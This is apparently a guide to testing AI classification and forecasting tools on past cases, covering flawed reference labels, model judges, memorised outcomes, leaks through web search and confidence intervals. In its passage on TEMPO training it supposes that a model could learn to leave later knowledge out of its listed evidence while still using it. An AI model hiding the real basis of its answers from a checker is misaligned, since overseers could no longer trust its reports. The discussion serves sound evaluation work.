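Longer instructions may not improve agreement between labellers much. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, had two high school students label documents using either a one-sentence description of what was relevant or five pages of guidelines written by an experienced lawyer. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 with the short version and 0.53 with the long one. With only one topic and two students, this is weak evidence, but an organisation should still measure agreement after writing its guidelines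 rather than assume they worked.

Someone then has to settle the disagreements. With three labellers, a majority vote can do this with little extra work. The usual alternative is to have a senior person or panel decide. They should see the file and the competing answers, but not who gave each answer. In the merger review, the senior lawyer sided with Team A on 796 documents and with Team B on 691, so trusting either team alone would have left hundreds of answers that the senior lawyer rejected. For medical panels, the FDA advises setting the criteria independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

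Letting the two labellers discuss the cases is riskier. When Webber's students reviewed documents together, their kappa rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. But only one of them moved closer to the official answers, and Webber suspected that this student had been drawn towards the other's view. Agreement figures should therefore come from labels recorded before any discussion. Majority votes also need care. In one of the Department for Transport's datasets, annotators had an average kappa of 0.67 with the majority answer but only 0.34 to 0.51 with each other, depending on the question, partly because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

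The organisation should keep every label, along with the final ruling and the reason for it. It can then report the tool's score separately for files the labellers agreed on and files they disagreed on. A tool that gets 95% of the undisputed files right and 60% of the disputed ones may be doing as well as anyone could. Deleting the disputed files would hide the difference between the two scores.

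For some tasks it is better to wait for a confirmed outcome. Within a year, a suspicious payment may be proven fraudulent or the invoice may be repaid. A patient's follow-up visits may answer a question that the scan left open. Waiting delays the test, however, and some cases will never be resolved.

### What a flawed reference does to the score

Even after all this, some reference answers will be wrong. Suppose the council has 10,000 files, of which 1,000 really contain a complaint. The tool has a true recall and specificity of 0.95. The staff who produced the reference answers have a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, so they marked 900 of the real complaints and 180 harmless files. If the tool's errors are independent of theirs, the backtest gives this table:

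| | Staff marked a complaint | Staff marked no complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the file | 855 + 9 = 864 | 95 + 441 = 536 |
| Tool does not flag it | 45 + 171 = 216 | 5 + 8,379 = 8,384 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 |

In each sum, the first number counts files that really contain a complaint and the second counts harmless files. Measured recall is 864 ÷ 1,080, or 0.80, so the tool appears to miss one complaint in five when it really misses one in twenty. Measured specificity is 8,384 ÷ 8,920, or about 0.94.

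The staff wrongly marked only 2% of harmless files, but harmless files are so common that this added 180 errors to the small set of positives. The tool correctly left 171 of those files unmarked, and the backtest counts every one as a miss. They make up about four in five of the tool's 216 apparent misses.

Now suppose the tool is as accurate as before but tends to err on the same files as the staff. In the extreme case, its 50 real misses are all among the 100 complaints that the staff missed, and its 450 false alarms include all 180 files that the staff wrongly marked.

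| | True value | Measured with independent errors | Measured with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity | 95% | 94% | 96% |

Real tools fall somewhere in between. Foody (2023) notes in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that independent errors in the reference usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while errors strongly correlated with the classifier's own make it look better. In one simulation, a classifier no better than a coin toss got a relatively high score because its errors coincided with those in the reference. In a milder, hypothetical example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a moderate correlation raises a test's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 96%.

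The tool is likely to make the same errors as staff if it learned from their past decisions, because it will have picked up their habits. Shared errors also occur when a file would mislead anybody. For example, if a tenant describes a gas leak as "a bit of a smell", both the caseworker and the tool may miss it.

If the tool and the reference err independently and the tester knows the reference's error rates, the tester can calculate the tool's true figures from the measured ones. This does not work when the two tend to err on the same cases. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, all the correction methods performed poorly in simulations with such shared errors.

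Comparisons between tools are more reliable than absolute scores. Webber cites work by Ellen Voorhees in which replacing one assessor's judgements with another's barely changed the ranking of search systems (a rank correlation of 0.94). This result depends on the assessors' errors not favouring any one system, so it would not apply when comparing a tool trained on the staff's decisions with one that wasn't.

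### Reviewers who start from the tool's answer

Asking staff to correct the tool's output is the quickest way to get reference answers, but those answers will then share some of the tool's errors. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring, so reviewers who correct a tool's output agree with it more than reviewers who start from scratch.

People anchor on each other's work too. Two researchers at the Department for Transport separately labelled 50 comments and reached a kappa of 0.77. For two other questions, each researcher checked a tenth of the other's finished labels, and the agreement score was 0.99. The questions differed, which may explain some of the gap. The Department's tool shows a similar gap, with an F1 score of 0.75 against independent labels and 0.93 against its own labels after staff corrected them, again on different questions.

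Blind labelling is the right design for deciding whether to rely on a tool, comparing it with human staff, or publishing an accuracy figure. Correcting the tool's output is defensible when the aim is a good final product, or when the organisation wants to know how much editing the output needs. It may also be the only practical choice for open-ended work such as listing themes, since two people starting from scratch would never write the same list. The result of correcting output should be called something like "share of labels that reviewers left unchanged" rather than "accuracy".

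A useful compromise is for each reviewer to record and lock a blind answer before seeing the tool's. If the reviewer then changes their mind, both answers stay on file with the reason for the change. The tool is scored against the blind answers, and the changes point to mistakes the reviewers made.

### Sorting the disagreements

When the tool's answer differs from the reference answer, a reviewer should find out why. The reviewer needs the file, the written definition and the two answers in random order, with no sign of which came from the tool. If only one answer is reasonable, the other is a tool error or a human error. If both are reasonable, the case is a legitimate difference. The organisation can report two scores for the tool, one that counts legitimate differences as errors and one that doesn't.

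Medical researchers use the term discrepant resolution for correcting the human errors found this way and reporting the improved score. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) describes it as the traditional way of dealing with an imperfect reference, but an FDA draft called it inadequate on its own, according to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*.

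Rechecking only the files where the tool and the human disagreed can raise the tool's score but never lower it. If the human was right, the score stays the same, and if the human was wrong, the tool gains a point. Files where both were wrong still count as correct for the tool, because nobody rechecks the files where they agreed.

In the shared-error example, the only disagreements are 320 files that the tool flagged and the staff did not. A perfect panel would find 50 real complaints among them and correct the reference, but the 50 complaints that both the tool and the staff missed would remain hidden. Measured recall would stay at 100% and measured specificity would rise from 96% to 97%, although the true figure for both is 95%.

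One solution, from the FDA's guidance, is to recheck all the disagreements plus a random sample of the agreements, then adjust the figures for the sampling. Suppose the panel also rereads one in ten of the 8,600 files that neither the tool nor the staff marked, and one in ten of the 1,080 that both did. It should find about five missed complaints in the first sample and 18 harmless files in the second. Multiplying those counts by ten brings the estimates of recall and specificity back to 95%. The recall estimate will have a wide margin of error because the sample contains so few missed complaints, but it will no longer be biased in the tool's favour.

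### Using another language model as the judge

Human labelling is slow, and some comparisons are tedious. If a tool proposes 12 themes and the human analysts found 10, somebody has to decide for each of 120 pairs whether the two themes mean the same thing. The Department for Transport used a language model for this, an approach known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

A model judge is also an imperfect reference, so the arithmetic above applies to it. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used nine language models to read radiologists' reports on 29,766 head scans and decide whether each described bleeding inside the skull. They then scored a commercial bleed detector against those answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same detector output scored 0.52 when GPT-4o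 was the only judge and 0.57 when all nine models voted.

Some of the judges' mistakes were systematic. The instructions used only the term "intracranial", and the models often counted scalp bruising as bleeding inside the skull. Voting doesn't remove an error that most of the models make. The radiologists could also see the detector's output when they wrote their reports, which may have biased the reference towards the detector before any language model read the reports.

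Validating a judge takes the same steps as validating any other tool:

1. Draw a random sample of the decisions that the judge will have to make, and have two people label them blind.
2. Adjust the judge's instructions on one part of the sample and score it once on the rest. Yes-or-no questions are a good starting point, since they worked best for the Department for Transport.
3. Calculate the judge's recall and specificity, and compare its agreement with the human labellers to their agreement with each other.
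4. If the judge will compare several tools, check its error rates on each tool's output separately. A judge built on the same model as one of the tools may share that tool's misreadings.
5. Repeat the check whenever the judge's model or instructions change.

The Department's judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.8 on labelled examples, which is decent, but its scores could still contain many errors. The sample in step 1 has to be random. Flanders and colleagues had two radiologists read 1,726 of the reports, mainly ones where the judges and the detector disagreed. The researchers excluded 236 of these (14%) as too vague or incomplete to classify. On the rest, the best judge had a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.72. The reports were a hard selection, and the researchers called these figures a conservative estimate, but excluding the unclear reports would tend to raise the figures.

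The judge's confidence is a poor guide to which decisions need a human check. The Department found that its theme-sorting models assigned a probability close to 100% to every answer, including those that human reviewers rejected. Disagreement between several judges may be a better signal, though it will miss the cases that all of them get wrong.

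## Checking whether the model already knows the outcomes

A language model can get a past case right because its training data included the outcome, even if the case file was carefully rebuilt and the reference answer is sound. Tools that search the web can also find the outcomes of cases that are missing from their training data.

### How a model learns a past case

Most directly, a model's training data may include the case itself, such as a published court judgment. It may also include the answer without the case, for example in a newspaper report that a patient won a negligence claim. Less obviously, it may include later text from which the answer can be inferred. Suppose an insurer tests a tool on a 2019 claim from a builder who went to prison for fraud in 2022. Training on reports of the trial could lead the model to flag the claim as suspicious, even if nothing in the training data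 mentions the claim.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o had seen particular documents. They gave it the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked it to write the rest. It completed 344 of them word for word, as well as 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019. GPT-4o had probably seen more of these texts than it completed, because a model can learn from a text it cannot recite.

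GPT-4o was also 91.2% accurate at predicting, from the description alone, whether a bill had passed the House of Representatives. Always answering "no" would have been 92.6% accurate, because only 7.4% of the bills passed. Ludwig and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's accuracy to training on the bills, but the word-for-word completions are much stronger evidence of contamination.

The likely exposure depends on where the past cases come from:

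| Source of the cases | Likely exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published court judgments | High | The facts and the outcome appear together, often with commentary elsewhere |
| Published medical case reports | High | The report usually ends with the diagnosis |
| Public comments on a proposed rule | High | The final rule summarises the comments and answers them |
| Internal coding sheets | Low unless shared | Only staff have seen the labels |
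| Patient files | Low unless shared | Confidentiality keeps them off the web |

These ratings reflect where the text appears and are not measurements. The developers of the best-known commercial models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check directly.

Staff may also expose files to a model without noticing, by pasting them into a chatbot whose provider trains on conversations. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers may have leaked 263 test sets to OpenAI by running them through its products. A confidential file can also describe a public event. A council's file on a collapsed stairwell may be private, but the model could have been trained on the local paper's coverage of the inquiry.

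### Looking for signs of memory

The half-text test is easy to repeat on an organisation's own files. Testers can also ask the model what it remembers. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks the model whether it recognises an event and tells it to give details it could only know from memory, such as a date or a final score. The details matter because a model may claim to remember something it does not. For a court case, the tester could ask for the date of the ruling and the damages, then check both against the record.

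*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a statistical check for large test sets. The tester asks the model only for the direction of the outcome, such as whether a share price rose or fell, and estimates how likely the model is to recall it. A regression then tests whether the model's forecasts predict outcomes better when recall is more likely. If they do, memory is probably contributing to the forecasts.

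A positive result from any of these tests is a good reason to drop a case or report it separately. A negative result is weak evidence that the model learned nothing about the outcome in training, because it may have picked up a hint about the builder's fraud without being able to name the claim.

### The "no training leakage" condition

According to Ludwig and colleagues, a score on past cases is a fair guide to performance on the wider group of cases the tester cares about when there is "no training leakage". In its simplest form, this condition requires that the test cases and the training data do not overlap, but a more general version allows overlap that does not distort the score.

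Let T stand for whether a case's text is in the training data, and D for whether the tester selected the case. Slightly simplified, the condition is:

average over selected cases of [P(T given D) ÷ P(T) − 1] × error = 0

The part in brackets measures how much more likely a case is to be in the training data if the tester selected it. Suppose a case has a 20% chance of being in the training data, but an 80% chance if the tester selected it, because testers pick cases from published reports. The ratio is 4, so the bracket is 4 − 1 = 3. If the model also makes fewer errors on cases it has read, the test overstates its performance.

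Testers can meet the condition by using only confidential files, or only documents written after the release of a model that no longer changes. Ludwig and colleagues also accept a random sample from a complete, well-defined collection, because random selection doesn't depend on what the developer trained the model on. This correctly measures performance on that collection, but the score includes any cases the model has memorised. A council's tool will read next year's letters, which no model has memorised, so its score on a random sample of old published letters could still be too high.

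### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

The standard check for contamination compares scores on cases from before and after the model's training cutoff. If the model does better on the older cases, the tester suspects memory. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison cannot settle the question, because a backtest score mixes three things:

- **Skill** is what the test is meant to measure: how well the model reasons from legitimate information.
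- **Recency** is legitimate background knowledge that varies with the distance from the cutoff. A model trained up to December 2025 has a better picture of the world in January 2026 than in December 2026.
- **Leakage** is memorised information about the outcome.

Recency and leakage can both make a model look better on older cases, so a gap in the scores could come from either.

Zhang and Stadie showed this on five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Each model got only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after its stated training cutoff, so it should not have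 memorised any of the answers.

The researchers split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how far the model beat a crowd of human forecasters on each. Four of the five models did significantly better against the crowd on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorised outcomes.

This result depends on the stated cutoffs being right. To check them, the researchers repeated the comparison for all five models on questions from March to July 2026. The gaps nearly vanished, so the stated cutoffs are unlikely to be very far off. The check would not detect training that ran a few months past a stated cutoff, because those months would mostly fall before March 2026.

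The researchers also proved a theorem that does not depend on these five models. Let g be the time between the training cutoff and the date the outcome became known, so that g is negative for older cases. Let x be the difficulty of the case. The average error that the tester observes, m, is then

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

where m₀ is the error the model would make using legitimate knowledge alone, and L is the reduction in error due to leakage. L is zero after the cutoff and zero or more before it. The inflation, B, is the average of L over the older cases.

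For those older cases, the tester sees only m. A model with a higher m₀ and more leakage would produce exactly the same scores. The scores alone therefore show only that

0 ≤ B ≤ average of (1 − m) over the older cases

If the average Brier score on older cases is 0.15, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. More test cases would make the 0.15 more precise but would not narrow this range. The upper end is unrealistic because, without knowing the outcomes, the model would have to be certain and wrong every time. If the tester assumes that the model would do no worse than always answering 50%, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.10. Even then, a model that appears to be a good forecaster could be a mediocre one.

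The theorem also means that equal scores on cases from before and after the cutoff do not prove that a test is free of leakage. Without leakage, the model might have scored lower on the older cases.

### Why a partial memory matters so much

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly for the score to suffer. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast part of the way from the honest forecast towards the true outcome:

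forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the share of the distance covered, from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (full memory). The remaining gap is (1 − w) times the honest gap. Because the Brier score squares the gap, the error falls to (1 − w)² of its honest value. The reduction is therefore

L = b₀ × [1 − (1 − w)²] = b₀ × w(2 − w)

where b₀ is the honest Brier score for the case.

If a model that doesn't know the outcome gives a claimant a 40% chance of winning, and the claimant won, its Brier score for that case is 0.6², or 0.36.

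| Share of leaked signal absorbed (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

When performance is measured by Brier score, a model that has already absorbed half the signal about the outcomes gets three quarters of the inflation it would get from absorbing all of it. The formula behind this figure applies only to Brier scores. For plain accuracy, absorbing half the signal produces half the full inflation.

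If the forecast without leakage had been 95%, b₀ would be only 0.0025, and even perfect recall of the outcome would barely change the score. Leakage inflates the score most on cases with surprising outcomes that the training data covered well. These are often the cases an organisation most wants to know about, so a single "contamination rate" for the whole test can be misleading.

To test the formula, the researchers planted leaks. They gave two copies of an open model extra training on the same general text, plus news-style documents about forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's left them out. Across 988 questions, one document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's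 predictions were reasonably close for most groups but too high for the hardest questions.

### Two ways to measure the inflation

Measuring the inflation requires information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources, each with its own assumption.

**A jump at a known cutoff.** A sudden rise in error at the model's training cutoff measures leakage, because memory of outcomes should stop there while background knowledge should fade gradually. If the average error is 0.15 for cases just before the cutoff and 0.19 for cases just after, the estimated leakage at that point is 0.04. This assumes that, without leakage, the error would have changed smoothly across that date. A change in the rules or the case mix in the same month would break the assumption, and so would a wrong cutoff date. The estimate is also of little use for judging leakage in cases from years earlier.

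To check for leakage, the tester runs a control, a second model that has not seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tool's error is 0.14 on older cases and 0.20 on newer ones, while the control's error rises from 0.19 to 0.22. Of the tool's 0.06 rise, recency accounts for 0.03 and leakage for the other 0.03, so the tool's adjusted error on the older cases is 0.17. The control can be less accurate than the tool overall, but without leakage, both models' errors must change by the same amount between the two periods. A control that is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge makes leakage look larger than it is. When the researchers used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo as a control, the estimated inflation for one model rose to 0.055, although a better-matched control had shown no significant leakage.

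The planted leaks were a fair test of the jump method, which found a jump of 0.052 at the right date and only 0.012 in the copy without outcomes. But the true average inflation on the planted questions was 0.024, less than half the estimate. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model had learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts after the cutoff worse and increased the jump.

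The evidence on commercial models is more limited. The researchers compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two related OpenAI models had submitted before the outcomes were known. They found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, but only 60 of the questions came from before that date. When they compared GPT-5.5 with models from other companies, the jump was 0.034, which was not statistically significant. They also used control models to test five other models and found no significant leakage, but those tests could reliably detect only inflation of roughly 0.05 to 0.10 or more.

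Those tests used a collection of 1,646 questions. An organisation with 300 archived files is unlikely to get a useful estimate from either method, and would do better to choose cases from the start whose outcomes the model can't already know.

### Leaks through search

Many AI tools search the web before answering. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that restricting the search in a backtest to pages from before the decision date often fails to keep the answer out. They used Google's date filter to collect about 100 pages for each of 393 forecasting questions with known answers. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%.

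The leaks came from four sources:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Surrounding content.** A 2016 article was harmless, but the "related articles" beside it included one about a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that there had not been one.

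On the 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer, nearly all the apparent benefit of search came from leaks. The model's average Brier score was 0.244 with no search results, 0.242 with leak-free pages, and 0.108 with seriously leaky ones. The researchers chose these questions because they had leaks, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. They also used the same model to detect the leaks and make the forecasts, although its leak ratings agreed fairly well with human ones.

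Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much leaked information models actually use. Their method splits a model's written explanation into individual claims and finds the earliest date on which each claim could have been public knowledge. It then reruns the model with different combinations of claims to see how much each one moves the prediction. This weight is the Shapley value, the average effect of adding the claim across every possible order. The leakage rate is the share of the total weight that comes from claims dated after the cutoff:

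leakage rate = sum of |weight| for leaked claims ÷ sum of |weight| for all claims

If three claims have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and one of the lighter ones is leaked, the rate is 20%.

They applied this to 2,769 forecasting questions. For 1,942 of them, the outcome came before every model's training cutoff, so a model could have remembered the answer or found it through search. For the other 827, the outcome came after every cutoff, so no model could have remembered it.

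| Model | Older questions, no search | Older questions, date-filtered search | Newer questions, no search | Newer questions, date-filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 13.1% | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7% | 8.9% | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 18.5% |

In the last column, about 17% to 19% of the weight rested on later information. The models could not have memorised these outcomes, so the leaks must have come from search. The low figures without search do not rule out memorisation, because the method checks only what a model writes in its explanation, and a model can remember an outcome without mentioning it.

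The same paper describes a system called TimeSPEC, which checks each claim's date and includes only valid claims in the final answer. It cut Qwen's leakage with search from 13.1% to 1.8%, but it needs extra searches and model calls.

Even with a perfect date filter, answers can leak in two other ways. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that search engines rank old pages using current knowledge. When they searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute appeared prominently, although few people outside the field had heard of it then. The choice of test cases can also give away the answer. If a test includes only questions settled by January 2024, the answer to "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" must be yes, because a no could not be settled until 2036.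 An archive of closed files can have the same problem if cases with certain outcomes take longer to close.

### Why telling the model to forget is not enough

Adding an instruction such as "answer as if it were 2018" did not stop GPT-4o from completing texts word for word when Ludwig and colleagues tested it. The model completed 330 bill descriptions exactly with the instruction, compared with 344 without it. For financial headlines, the number of exact completions rose from 60 to 73.

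Telling a model to ignore everything after a given date works better for direct questions than for indirect ones. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this instruction on three models. They changed their answers as intended on about 82.5% of direct factual questions, such as who was president. The success rate fell to 19.2% when the question didn't mention the later event but the event affected the answer. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Backtests mostly depend on how well the model handles these indirect cases, since a case file seldom includes a direct question about the later event.

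Models built to reason at length did better on the indirect questions, with about 70% correct for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for OpenAI's o3. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that simply telling GPT-4o to think step by step made it do worse, perhaps because it brought up more of the later facts. With their own prompts, which tell the model to restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it, the best result on the indirect questions was 71% correct.

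None of these percentages is a general success rate. With the same instruction and the same way of counting success, GPT-4o scored 14% in the first paper and 57% in the second, which used a narrower selection of questions. A model that gives the expected answer may also still have been influenced by the knowledge, since it may have worked out which answer the tester wanted.

#### Training a model to respect the date

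*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains the model instead of changing the instruction. The model produces several answers to each case, with a dated list of evidence, and a checker counts the claims that come from after the cutoff. If any answer in the group contains such a claim, the reward depends only on avoiding them. An answer with none gets 1, an answer with one gets 0.61, and each further claim lowers the reward. The model is rewarded for accuracy only when no answer in the group contains such a claim.

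They trained two open models to rank stocks, predict athletes' salaries and predict the outcomes of American appeal cases. The share of claims from after the cutoff fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. On the legal cases, it fell from about 2% to under 1%. The prediction score on those cases (1 minus the Brier score) rose from 0.757 to 0.804 for one model and from 0.675 to 0.741 for the other.

These results are good, but the checker examines only the evidence that the model lists. Training could teach a model to leave later knowledge out of its explanation while still using it. The share-ranking results give some reason to worry about this. The task was to rank companies by their returns over the six months from December 2019, using only earlier information. The trained models scored about 0.63, where random ranking scores 0.5. Zhang, Chen and Stadie argue in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* that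 a model which ranks shares well over this period is probably using later knowledge, because nobody could have foreseen the pandemic. The untrained models scored slightly below 0.5 on share returns from after their training cutoffs.

The method needs a model whose internal weights the tester can change, a dated set of training cases for each task, and about six hours of training per model and task. An organisation that plans to buy a commercial tool would test a different model from the one it will use.

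### Practical defences and their costs

| Defence | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided after the model's release | Memory of the outcome | Few cases at first, and a fresh set for each new model |
| Unpublished cases | Memory, if nobody shared the files or reported the outcome | Secure access to the tool, and a check on where each file has been |
| Altered names and facts | Some recognition of known cases | Staff time, and possibly a different correct answer |
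| Search switched off | Leaks through search | The test covers a different tool from the one in use |
| A model trained only on older text | Memory, by design | A separate model for each date, and no direct result for the commercial tool |

Using cases from after the model's training cutoff is the strongest defence against it remembering the outcomes, but the stated cutoff is not a safe dividing line. Paleka and colleagues tested a GPT-4o version with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, because the press had already discussed a possible visit, but developers don't promise that the training data contains nothing from after the stated cutoff. The release date is safer, provided that the supplier does not update the model or its built-in instructions afterwards.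 Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts changed from month to month without any announcement.

The strictest check is to collect the tool's answers before anyone knows the outcome, as in a silent trial. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes a test that records models' estimates of economic statistics before the statistics are officially released. Testers then have to wait for the outcome, which may take days for a statistic or years for a lawsuit.

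**Unpublished cases** suit most organisations better, because organisations already have their own. The tester should ask who has held each file, whether anybody put it into a public chatbot and whether the press reported the outcome. If the supplier keeps the files for training, that can make them unusable in later tests, so the contract should forbid it.

**Altering the names and facts** may not stop a model from recognizing a case, and it can invalidate the known answer. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* cites work by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu in which masking failed to stop a model from recalling economic and financial figures. Distinctive facts can identify a lawsuit without any names, and it is hard to know what to mask in a bill about the boundary of a national park. Changing the facts disguises a case better, but if a tenant's letter reports damp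 instead of a gas smell, somebody has to decide again whether it is a safety complaint.

Switching search off does not remove outcomes the model learned in training, and it makes the test unfair if the tool normally relies on search. A better option is to have the tool search a copy of the relevant web pages or legal database saved before the outcome. El Lahib and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. Few organisations will have saved a copy at the right time, so most may have to build one from sources with known publication dates.

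**Models trained only on older text** include Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. Their training text stops at a chosen date, so they cannot have memorised anything later. They are useful for research on historical data, and could in principle serve as the clean control model. But a backtest of ChronoGPT doesn't measure how well a different model would perform. As a control for a much stronger commercial model, ChronoGPT could also benefit less from recent knowledge, which would exaggerate the leakage.

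A low score on cases the model may have memorised can still rule a tool out. Memorisation usually raises scores, so a tool that does badly even on famous published cases is unlikely to do better on new ones. A high score needs to be confirmed on cases the model could not have memorised.

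## Calculating error rates and their uncertainty

Suppose the council draws 200 files at random from its archive, has a panel decide the correct answer for each, and runs the tool on them once. The tool gets eight wrong, an error rate of 4%. A different random sample of 200 files would probably have given a slightly different rate, so the 4% needs a margin of error.

### An interval for eight errors in 200

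The usual margin is a 95% confidence interval. If the council repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true error rate. A good formula for test sets of this size is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Eight errors in 200 cases give an interval of 2.0% to 7.7%. If the council had set a limit of 5% beforehand, this test would not show that the tool meets it. To keep the top of the interval below 5%, the tool could make at most three errors in 200 cases.

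Many people use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.3% to 6.7%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended it for testing language models, and it works well with thousands of cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that its intervals are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred cases. In simulations with 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If the tool makes no errors in the test, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the tool is certain to be perfect. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval, another common choice, too wide.

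More cases narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Cases | Errors | Error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 200 | 8 | 4% | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| 800 | 32 | 4% | 2.8% to 5.6% |
| 3,200 | 128 | 4% | 3.4% to 4.7% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. The interval reflects only the chance involved in which cases were sampled. It doesn't account for wrong reference answers or for a model that has memorised the outcomes, and using more cases won't correct either problem.

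### Rare serious errors

Some errors, such as missing a report of a gas leak, are so serious that the council hopes to see none. Finding none in the test doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n.

By the exact calculation, 59 cases with no errors support a claim that the error rate is "under 5%". A claim of "under 1%" takes about 300 such cases, and "under 0.1%" about 3,000. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so "under 1%" then takes about 475 cases. The council should fix the number of cases in advance, because a tester who keeps adding cases until the error rate looks low enough will sometimes get a low rate by luck.

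The n in this rule must count only cases in which the error could have happened. Suppose four of the 200 files mention gas and the tool flagged all four. Only those four files tested whether the tool misses gas leaks, so the upper limit on its miss rate is 53%, not the 1.5% that comes from dividing 3 by 200. (The 53% comes from an exact calculation, because the 3/n shortcut is too rough below about 30 cases.) To support a claim that the tool misses fewer than 5% of gas leaks, the council would need 59 letters about gas leaks, with none missed.

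### Recall needs enough real complaints

The same problem affects recall. Suppose 20 of the 200 files contain a real safety complaint, and the tool's eight errors are three missed complaints and five false alarms.

| Measure | Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 8 of 200, or 4% | 2% to 8% |
| Specificity | 175 of 180, or 97% | 94% to 99% |
| Recall | 17 of 20, or 85% | 64% to 95% |

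The recall figure is of little use for decisions, because it could have come from a tool that misses one complaint in twenty or one that misses one in three.

Measuring a recall of 85% to within about five points either way requires roughly 200 real complaints. Finding that many means reading about 2,000 random files if 10% of files contain a complaint, or about 10,000 if 2% do. The council can reduce the reading by adding known complaints to the sample and weighting the results. A test report should state the number of real positives next to the recall figure, because a test on 10,000 documents measures recall very imprecisely if only 30 of them were relevant.

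### Related cases count for less

The Wilson formula assumes that each case is a separate draw. That assumption would fail if the council had instead picked 50 addresses at random and taken four letters from each. Letters from one address often describe the same problem in the same words, so a tool that misreads one will tend to misread the others.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

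design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the tool's results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With four letters per address and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 letters give about as much information as 105 independent ones, so the interval widens from 2.0–7.7% to 1.6–9.6%.

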